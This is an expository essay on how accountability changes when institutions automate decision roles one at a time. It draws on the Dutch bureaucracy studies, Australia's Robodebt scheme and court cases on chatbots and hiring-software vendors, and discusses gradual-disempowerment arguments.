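# Accountability when an institution's decision roles are automated one at a time

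## What accountability requires and how a decision is divided into roles

In the study of institutions, accountability is the duty of decision-makers to answer for their decisions to a body that can judge the answer and act on it. Banks, insurers, online platforms and armed forces make decisions that seriously affect people, and they seldom make them in one step. Someone gathers the facts, someone weighs them, someone decides, a superior may have to approve the decision, and somebody else handles complaints. Each of these jobs is a *decision role*, and the roles in order form a *decision chain*.

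Institutions have handed decision roles to software since the 1960s, often one at a time. A lender might buy a scoring model, years later let it approve small loans without an underwriter, and later have a language model draft the refusal letters. Each step looks modest, and the people who remain keep their job titles. The effect on accountability is harder to see, because accountability is a relation between several parties and no single employee performs it.

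### The accountability relation

Accountability has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a paper on software agents, cites a review by Kaba that counted 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a narrow and widely borrowed definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and a *forum*, the body to which the actor answers, such as a court, regulator, appeal panel, legislature or superior officer. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

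Each part of the definition excludes something. An apology that a company publishes when it chooses to does not count as accountability, because the company was not obliged to give it. A statement to the world at large does not count either, because no particular forum receives it and can ask further questions. Scholars disagree about whether a relation without sanctions can qualify. Bovens agrees with those who think something must be at stake, but prefers the looser word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without being able to impose formal penalties. The possibility of consequences is enough, so a bank that passes an inspection with no findings was still accountable to the inspector.

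One actor usually faces several forums, which apply different standards. A court will ask whether a bank broke the law when it refused a particular loan, while a regulator may care more about the pattern across ten thousand refusals. Bovens wrote about public bodies, mainly those of the European Union. His definition also fits private companies fairly well, although fewer forums can hold them to account. For example, no parliament can force a lender's credit director to resign.

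Accountability also requires an actor that can answer for its conduct. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions treat a person or body as answerable because they expect it to justify conduct, submit to judgment and bear consequences, and that an AI system lacks these capacities. Software can generate text that reads like a justification, but it cannot be punished with a fine or dismissal. So when software takes over a role, a person or organisation must take on the duty to answer for it, or that duty lapses. The paper also argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave no suitable actor, and that no amount of effort will produce accountability until the arrangement changes. It draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which are good evidence of how specialists describe such arrangements but weak evidence of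 how common they are.

### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Three related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, but an example shows how they differ. Suppose a bank clerk drops a digit from an applicant's yearly income, an underwriter refuses the loan without opening the payslip, and the applicant loses a house.

*Responsibility*, in the moral sense, belongs to individuals. By the usual tests, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, though negligent ignorance is no excuse. The clerk and the underwriter are probably both responsible. *Liability* is legal, and a court may order the bank to pay even if nobody ever identifies the clerk. *Transparency* means that information is open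 to view, but the bank can publish its lending criteria and refusal rate without anyone having to explain the missing digit to the applicant. Accountability begins when the applicant takes the refusal to an ombudsman who can demand the file, ask the underwriter why nobody compared the form with the payslip, find against the bank and press it to reopen the application.

An inquiry can be very transparent and still provide very little individual accountability. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and issued a 567-page report that recommended reorganising several agencies. It chose not to blame any individual, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson grants that the political calculation was understandable but thinks it had serious drawbacks, including that officials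 learned less about how to act in future.

Technical records raise the same difficulty. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that a log can serve as evidence before a forum but cannot replace the forum. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of the documents, and a way to contest what the agent had done was clearly visible in one. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and measured what developers publish, so undisclosed appeal routes may well exist. Their argument about logs does not depend on these counts.

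Accountability also differs from *control*, which includes every means of directing conduct beforehand, such as a limit on the loans an officer may approve. Accountability comes afterwards, when someone asks the officer to justify a loan, although people who expect to be asked tend to behave differently in advance.

### The roles in a decision chain

Most chains that end in a decision about a person or a target contain eight roles. Fact-gathering assembles the evidence, and scoring turns it into a rating, an estimate or a ranking. Deciding selects the outcome, and signing commits the institution to it. Explaining gives the reasons to the person affected or to a superior. Hearing appeals reopens individual cases, and auditing examines how the chain performs across many. Setting policy fixes the rules that everyone else applies.

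The table shows who typically held each role before automation. Titles differ between institutions, and small ones give several roles to the same person.

| Role | Bank (loan) | Insurer (claim) | Platform (reported post) | Targeting cell (strike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-gathering | Loan officer or clerk | Claims adjuster | Users who report posts; moderator who reads them | Intelligence analysts |
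| Scoring | Credit analyst | Adjuster or specialist who estimates the loss | Moderator who grades severity | Analysts who rate the target and estimate civilian harm |
| Deciding | Underwriter | Claims examiner | Moderator | Commander, with a legal adviser |
| Signing | Branch manager or credit committee for larger loans | Claims manager above a set amount | Usually nobody separate; a team lead in hard cases | Commander, or a higher authority where expected harm is greater |
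| Explaining | Loan officer | Claims handler, by letter | Moderator or support staff, by short notice | Commander, in reports to superiors |
| Hearing appeals | Senior underwriter, then an ombudsman or court | Internal appeals unit, then an outside reviewer or court | Second moderator | Nobody before the strike; investigators afterwards |
| Auditing | Internal auditors and bank examiners | Internal auditors and insurance regulators | Quality reviewers | Inspectors general and military investigators |
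| Setting policy | Board and chief credit officer | Claims director and drafters of policy terms | Content policy team | Government and senior command, through rules of engagement |

Some of these people answer for the decision, and others question them about it. The appeal reviewer and the auditor are questioners, acting as forums inside or close to the institution. A middle manager can do both, calling subordinates to account and answering to a director. Automation can therefore remove either someone who could answer for the decision, such as the underwriter, or someone who could question it, such as the appeal reviewer. In the targeting column, the person whom a strike is meant to hit has no appeal, with or without software, so accountability depends more on the checks before the strike and the investigation after it.

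Signing has its own row because the signatory may know very little. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, distinguishes authority, which is permission to commit an organisation, from accountability, which is the obligation to give an account to a forum. Hill describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but the analyst's doubts can be lost before the approval. The executive then has full authority to approve the recommendation but a poor basis for answering questions about it later. Hill's account is theoretical and untested, and Hill notes that large organisations had this problem long before AI. Automation adds speed and volume, and makes it easier to produce a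 document that looks complete.

### Three positions for a human

Automating a role rarely removes people from it entirely. Spain's government data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes three positions a person can keep, with an everyday example of each.

*Approving each case*, often called "human in the loop", means that software prepares the decision and a person makes it. In a benefits office, software might extract data from an applicant's documents, check the data against other registers and draft a decision, which an employee then approves or corrects and signs. *Monitoring and intervening*, or "human on the loop", means that the software acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when an analyst oversees a fraud system that blocks payments. *Setting rules while reviewing totals*, called "human in command" on the portal, means that people decide what the system may do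 and how much error they will tolerate, audit the results and can suspend the system. An authority could oversee software that chooses which premises to inspect in this way.

Institutions move away from case-by-case approval as the number of decisions grows. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), acknowledges in its non-binding guide to human oversight under the European Union's AI Act that human participation in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. AESIA also says that the less people can oversee a system, the more checking and governance it needs, and that final responsibility stays with the people at the organisations that provide and use it.

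A person's position in the decision process determines what they can sensibly answer for. An employee who approves each benefits claim can answer for a given claim, at least if they read it. Approving a claim without examining it is rubber-stamp review, which is common enough to need its own tests. A fraud analyst can explain why a bad run of blocked payments went on for an hour, but may never have seen the payment a particular customer complains about. A manager who sees only totals can defend the error rate and the rule behind it.

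The labels are also ambiguous. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, warns that "in the loop" means little until one specifies how far the loop extends. An officer who approves every strike is in the loop for the deciding role but may have had no part in producing the list of targets. A useful description of human oversight therefore gives both the person's position relative to the loop and the role it applies to.

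### From officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the best early account of a chain passing through these stages. It traces how Dutch agencies moved from officials who met the public, to officials who sat at screens, to systems that handled ordinary cases without an official.

Student grants show the change step by step. The officials who awarded grants once knew many of their applicants and had wide *discretion*, the freedom to choose among outcomes the rules allowed. Some telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. But discretion also led to bad decisions. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education, and officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Line managers had to sign the decisions, which gave them some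 control over how officials used their discretion.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store data and print decisions. Printing decisions required standard categories, which required a standard assessment, which required the same information from every applicant. Automating one step therefore forced the agency to formalise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. From then on a person assessed an application only if the student objected. After a reorganisation that began around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too.

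The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but much faster. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances of a case. Then a new law moved these offences out of criminal law, and a new computer system came with it. Cameras recorded the car, administrative staff entered the data, and the collection agency's computers issued a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law gave nobody that power. The penalty notice initially had no telephone number on it.

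Both chains still involved discretion. A system designer or a legal specialist on the design staff now had to decide what a vague term in the statute meant before a computer could apply it. Bovens and Zouridis regard these people as the successors of the officials at the counter, except that one of their choices settles thousands of cases. In one example they give, a forum did review such a choice, when an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the grants system had translated the rules on travel expenses. One gain was that an official's dislike of a student could no longer affect a grant. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies that found decisions were of better legal quality where expert systems fully supported them.

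Their argument applies only partly to the four institutions in the table. It covers large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, which fits consumer lending fairly well and the choice of military targets badly. The Dutch systems also used rules that people had written and could read, whereas a machine-learning model derives its weightings from data. Discretion still seems to shift towards designers when agencies use machine learning. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes discretion as concentrating in a small number of system designers and data analysts, and adds that AI systems increasingly influence how officials use their remaining discretion. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, similarly criticises current practice because the human reviewer is often involved only after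 others have fixed the objectives and trade-offs. Santoro's main example is a hypothetical city, so it explains how this happens but doesn't show how often.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Two further concepts describe how a search for the person to blame can fail. The older is the *problem of many hands*. Thompson (1980) observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone equally, distorts the idea of responsibility, so Thompson preferred to examine each person's contribution and excuse. A common excuse in organisations is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson rejects it because if it works for one official, it works for all of them in turn, and then nobody is responsible. Automation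 adds contributors, including the system's designers and its *vendor*, the outside company that supplies it.

A *responsibility gap* exists when harm occurs and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps learning from the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, seriously harming a business deal. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the building's operator gave no faulty command. Philosophers and lawyers dispute whether such gaps exist. Even if they do, someone may still be accountable. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for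 selling such elevators without a proper warning, and a forum could certainly require the building's owner to explain the decision to install one.

A decision chain can therefore lose some parts of its accountability while keeping others. In the Dutch grants office of the early 1980s, an official still approved each decision and a student could still object to it, but it is doubtful whether the official who pressed the button could have justified the result to anyone. The question for each role that an institution hands to software is which parts of the accountability relation survive and which fail first.

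## Listing what each role contributes before it is automated

Before an institution automates a role, someone has to write down what the person in that role contributes to decisions. Job descriptions are a poor guide because they list tasks, such as processing claims within five days, and leave out much of what matters when a decision goes wrong.

### Six contributions

For each role in the chain, the institution records whether and how the person makes six contributions:

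- *Verifying facts*: comparing the file with the world, for example by ringing an employer.
- *Judging the individual case*: noticing that the usual rule gives a bad result for this person, and having the power to act on it.
- *Refusing or escalating*: declining to carry out a step, or taking it to someone senior.
- *Explaining*: telling the person affected, or a superior, why the decision came out as it did.
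- *Testifying afterwards*: giving a court, ombudsman or inquiry a first-hand account.
- *Bearing consequences*: standing to lose pay, a post or a licence over bad conduct.

The list names, beside each contribution, the person, body or system that will supply it after the change, or says "nobody" if none will. Software can often supply part of the first four contributions. It can leave records for an inquiry, but a person has to answer the inquiry's questions, and only a person or an organisation can bear consequences.

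### A benefits office in three steps

A benefits office might have seven roles. An intake clerk collects the forms, a verifier checks declared income with employers, and an assessor works out the entitlement. A team leader signs the decisions and a helpline officer explains them. An appeals officer reconsiders disputed decisions using the papers already in the file, and an auditor samples finished cases to see whether they followed the rules.

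The office first replaces the verifier with software that compares declared income with annual tax records. Managers see little risk, since the assessor still reads every file and rings the employer when a figure looks odd. A year later software takes over the assessment too. The managers point out that a team leader still signs the decisions, and that applicants who disagree can phone the helpline for an explanation and then appeal. In the third year a chatbot replaces the helpline officer, who explained decisions and also, when a caller disputed an income figure, rang the employer and had the file corrected. The chatbot explains decisions accurately at any hour, and the managers assume that explaining was all the helpline did.

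| Contribution | Original chain | After matching software | After assessment software | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying facts | Verifier, assessor, helpline officer | Assessor, helpline officer | Helpline officer | Nobody |
| Judging the individual case | Assessor, appeals officer | Assessor, appeals officer | Appeals officer | Appeals officer |
| Refusing or escalating | Verifier, assessor, helpline officer, team leader | Assessor, helpline officer, team leader | Helpline officer, team leader | Team leader, who sees only batches |
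| Explaining | Assessor, helpline officer | Assessor, helpline officer | Helpline officer, from the software's reason codes | Chatbot, from the same codes |
| Testifying afterwards | Everyone who handled the file | Assessor, helpline officer, team leader | Helpline officer, team leader | Team leader, who has read no files |
| Bearing consequences | Individual staff and the director | Individual staff and the director | Team leader and the director | Team leader and the director |

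Each proposal looked reasonable compared with the office as it was the year before. The third removed the last person who checked income figures with employers, but the managers could not see this in the proposal because the helpline officer called employers out of habit, and no job description mentioned it. An applicant with a wrong figure in the file can still appeal, but the appeals officer will rule on that same figure. The auditor will then confirm that the software applied the rules to it correctly, so the loss shows up only when the current chain of roles is compared with the original.

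Researchers at the Santander bank's AI lab have proposed a way to track this kind of accumulation. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, score each role from 0 to 1 on four risks: lost know-how, lost resilience, regulatory exposure and lost trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them keeps a person involved. They also define *automation debt*, the risk that builds up when subtasks that are each safe to automate add up to a fragile process. Their measure is the share of working time that the institution has automated:

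ρ = minutes in automated subtasks ÷ minutes in all subtasks

A ρ of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless a regulator requires a human in at least one of the remaining subtasks. ρ counts everything automated so far, not just the latest step. But minutes are a poor proxy for contributions. Suppose a claim in the invented office took 60 minutes of staff time, of which verification took 18, assessment 20 and the helpline 4. After the third step, all three are automated and ρ is 42/60, or 0.70, so no warning appears even though nobody verifies income any more. The exception for required humans also seems generous, since a legally required reviewer may approve everything unread. The lab's staff set the weights by consensus and tried the method on stylised roles, so it is still a proposal, and nobody has tested it against outcomes.

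### Robodebt

Australia lost a verification step in much the same way, at national scale. The scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The inquiry's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), first describes the earlier process. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office, and had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Each year compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted each recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

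Under Robodebt, the mismatch alone could produce a debt. Recipients had to explain it online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no income and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would turn this into $500 in all 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have had undeclared income while on benefits and to owe money back.

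The burden of proof had moved to the recipients. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty to the debt.

The department removed the human check in two steps. In 2015 it ran a pilot and a manual version, in which officers still handled cases but already relied on the tax figure when a recipient did not answer. The online version then removed most of the officers in September 2016. To anyone who compared it only with the 2015 version, it would have looked like an existing practice moving online. The department had once reviewed 20,000 files a year and now sent 20,000 notices a week, although its pilots had shown that only about 40 per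 cent of people made contact. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase.

The government had identified 866,857 mismatches for the first three financial years, and it expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

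Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed a ministerial briefing that included the department's advice that the law would have to change. By 3 March the version of the plan for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so much in that time.

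The forums outside the two departments did not stop the scheme either. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman pressed for the earlier legal advice in 2017, senior officials handed it over with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers cited that report against their critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging alone did not prove them. The department corrected those cases without appealing and kept averaging in all the others. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that the practice was unlawful, but nobody had the draft finalised. The government stopped averaging in November 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence.

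Individual officials faced consequences late. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reported 97 breaches by 12 current and former public servants. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that Mark Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It also concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove criminal offences.

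### What Australia has done since

The commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language notice that a system was in use, and independent experts could examine the system's rules. The commission separately proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems.

Three years later Australia still has no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, with uneven safeguards. The department consulted the public in late 2024, and in July 2026 the government again promised to develop a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private bill on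 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, it would bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, concludes that the reforms made or planned so far protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

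Automation has meanwhile continued. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) reported in October that some of the most severe automated welfare penalties would resume, more than two years after the government began suspending them over a faulty IT system. The responsible department said it was changing the system and improving staff training. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes newer assessments in which a reviewer can only order the system to decide again. If that is accurate, the appeal role still exists, but the reviewer can no longer judge the individual case.

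### Refusal

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned her department about its errors, a contribution that no job description lists. From early 2016 she questioned the use of averaging with her supervisor and an internal help desk, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department that it was raising debts that did not exist. Nobody acted on the warning, and she left that July, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*.

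Refusal in this broad sense includes sending a file back, declining to sign, asking awkward questions and resigning. Software can route unusual files to a person, but its designers decide in advance what counts as unusual, and Robodebt's fault was in how it handled ordinary files. Taylor objected to the rule itself. A language model might also flag a doubtful rule, but the managers who want the rule control the model's instructions, and the model cannot resign.

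Refusal is an unreliable check, and Taylor's did not stop the scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission wrote that almost all the officials it investigated "failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged". Serena Wilson had emailed her concerns about averaging while the proposal was taking shape, two years before she misled the Ombudsman. Still, Taylor could later tell the commission what she had seen and whom she had warned, because she had handled the files. An institution can roughly count refusals by checking returned files, help-desk queries and unsigned approvals, and by asking staff what they have declined to do.

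### Institutions that need people

A government can easily ignore one official who refuses, but if it needs thousands of officials, it has to consider what they will tolerate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build a much larger argument on this dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think institutions serve people partly because people steer them openly, through votes and purchases, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and compliance. This need limits how far institutions can neglect people. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

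If AI systems do the work, the second reason weakens without anyone intending it. The first may weaken too, because people whose labour nobody needs have less to bargain with. Competition makes this hard to resist, since firms and states that keep people in their roles may lose to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues cite a partial precedent in states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on their taxes. This evidence is suggestive at best, since oil states still employ human officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that did not depend on its people.

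Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people organise, fight back and reverse course. Robodebt partly supports both views. Journalists, welfare groups and recipients who sued helped to end it, but averaging continued for almost three years after the beginning of 2017, by which time the commission considered the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality apparent.

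*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers another, political reply, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to survive, but fear that politicians will come to rely on AI systems for answers about which laws to pass and what the law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that delegations which are reasonable one by one can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. But it argues that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the rules and take authority back, and that disempowerment is permanent only if they lose those ways and have no realistic means of restoring them. Nobody can yet settle whether that would happen to a whole civilisation, but a single benefits office can at least find out whether anyone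 there can still overrule the software.

### The chain as it worked

A manager could fairly reply that the human chain often worked badly. The Dutch grants official who gave a girl less money because she could sew was using individual judgment. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) cites Sparks and Jayaram (2022), who argue that automating such work frees people from officials' arbitrary will and deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. Australia's older process also had faults. Officers left most mismatches unexamined and sometimes used averaging themselves, though in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* notes that the commission accepted that automation "when done well" can make decisions more consistent and accurate.

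The objection is right about consistency, but consistency does not replace the other contributions. Robodebt applied one rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and the rule was wrong. The objection does establish that the baseline must be the chain as it worked, because the official diagram can overstate or understate what a role contributes. If a team leader signed 400 decisions last month and changed none, the list should show that the signature verified nothing, so automating it will lose little verification. If the helpline officer corrected 30 income figures in the same month, the list should count that as verification, even if the diagram does not.

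Finding out what each role contributes means sampling closed files, counting how often each role changed a result, and sitting with staff while they work. The institution dates the resulting list and consults it each time it considers authorising another step in the automation. It may knowingly give up a contribution, or find that software supplies one better than people did. The list is easiest to make before the first change, while the people who know how the roles work together are still there. To reconstruct later how Robodebt began and operated, the commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

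## Working out who answers in law after each role is automated

After an institution lists what it will lose when software takes over a role, it still has to work out who would be liable if the new arrangement harmed someone. Liability depends mostly on what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove.

### Three kinds of liability

Some duties fall on the institution itself. A bank that has promised a borrower ten days to pay breaks the contract if it demands the money on day five, whether a clerk or a program sends the demand. Many statutory duties work the same way, including a lender's duty to give reasons for refusing credit. So does *strict liability*, under which a defendant must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. These duties still apply after full automation because the claimant does not have to prove anything about an employee. Sometimes the automation is the alleged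 breach. Policyholders are suing the insurer UnitedHealth in contract because its policy documents said that clinical staff would make coverage decisions.

Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. When an underwriter refuses a loan, a court can look at how the underwriter handled the file. When software refuses it, the court has to look at how people chose, tested and supervised the software. The bank is the likely defendant either way, since employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. But in the software case the claimant needs test results, purchasing papers and complaint records, all of which the bank or its vendor holds.

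The third kind of liability requires a state of mind. Fraud, intentional discrimination and most serious crimes depend on what somebody knew or meant, and command responsibility in war depends partly on what a commander knew. This liability becomes harder to establish as institutions remove the people who would have had the required knowledge or intent. An underwriter who deliberately turns down older applicants has discriminated intentionally, but if a model replaces the underwriter and learns to turn them down, its managers may be unaware of the pattern and there may be nobody who intended it.

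| Kind of liability | What the claimant must show | Underwriter decides with the help of a score | Software decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the institution | A broken contract or statute, or a harm that strict liability covers | The bank answers | The bank answers |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care that caused the loss | The bank answers for how the underwriter handled the file | The bank answers for how its staff chose, tested and supervised the software; the vendor may answer too |
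| Knowledge or intent | That a person knew or meant it | The underwriter answers, and often the bank | Possibly nobody, unless a manager or designer knew |

### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia dealt with a company that had automated the role of explaining. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused the claim.

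Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

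Rivers decided the case in negligence, so it does not make companies automatically liable for their chatbots. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. He did not look for a careless employee, and the airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company that could show careful testing and prompt correction would have had a stronger defence. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, though its reasoning about the chatbot's legal status seems sound.

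### Whether anyone made a decision

Before a court can review a government decision, it must find that one was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, keyed some information into a template, and a computer produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, if it was paid by 30 January 2015.

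Celantano had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax. He had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The office later called the letter a mistake and cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still held that nobody had made a decision about the interest, because a decision generally needs both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an act that expresses it, and Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought officials should not be able to disown a letter by showing that they had been thinking something else, and wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot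 be static" as more decisions are automated. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

The majority did not hold that computers cannot make decisions, and they accepted that their definition might not suit every issue. They thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often, but Kerr doubted this. Some Australian statutes already provide that a computer's output stands as the agency's decision. Even so, the ruling is awkward for any agency whose staff send letters they have not read, because the recipient cannot tell from the letter whether an official reached the conclusion in it.

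Late in the case, Pintarich also argued that the letter had created a contract, and he invoked *estoppel*, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Both arguments depend mainly on what the office conveyed to him, so Celantano's thoughts would have mattered much less. The court refused to consider either argument because Pintarich had not raised it at trial.

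### When the vendor answers

When an institution buys software instead of building it, the vendor becomes another possible defendant. The leading American case concerns Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) points out that Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

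Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Judge Rita Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker takes no part in choosing whom to hire. According to the complaint, Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

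In the same order, Lin allowed Mobley's *disparate impact* claims to proceed. These concern practices that harm one group more than others, regardless of intent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and awareness of a harmful effect is not intent.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly supplied a tool that screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it had no idea. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were not liable either, Lin wrote, it appeared that nobody would be. Treating the vendor as an agent solves that problem, but only because somebody at the vendor knew. If the tool had picked up the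 pattern from old hiring data and nobody had noticed, a claim of intentional discrimination would probably fail against everyone, and rejected applicants would have to rely on disparate impact. Chang notes that an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, although private plaintiffs can still sue.

Control is a weak point in the agency theory. In ordinary agency law the principal has the right to control the agent, but employers cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules or watch them operate. Lin used the lack of tight control as a reason to hold the vendor liable, since pressure on employers alone might not affect the vendor. A sceptic could reply that a supplier nobody controls is an independent contractor, not an agent. Chang answers that employers keep enough control if they can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit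 the results, override a rejection or end the contract. That seems right for an employer that can do these things in practice, but it is less convincing if the employer never learns that the software has rejected anyone.

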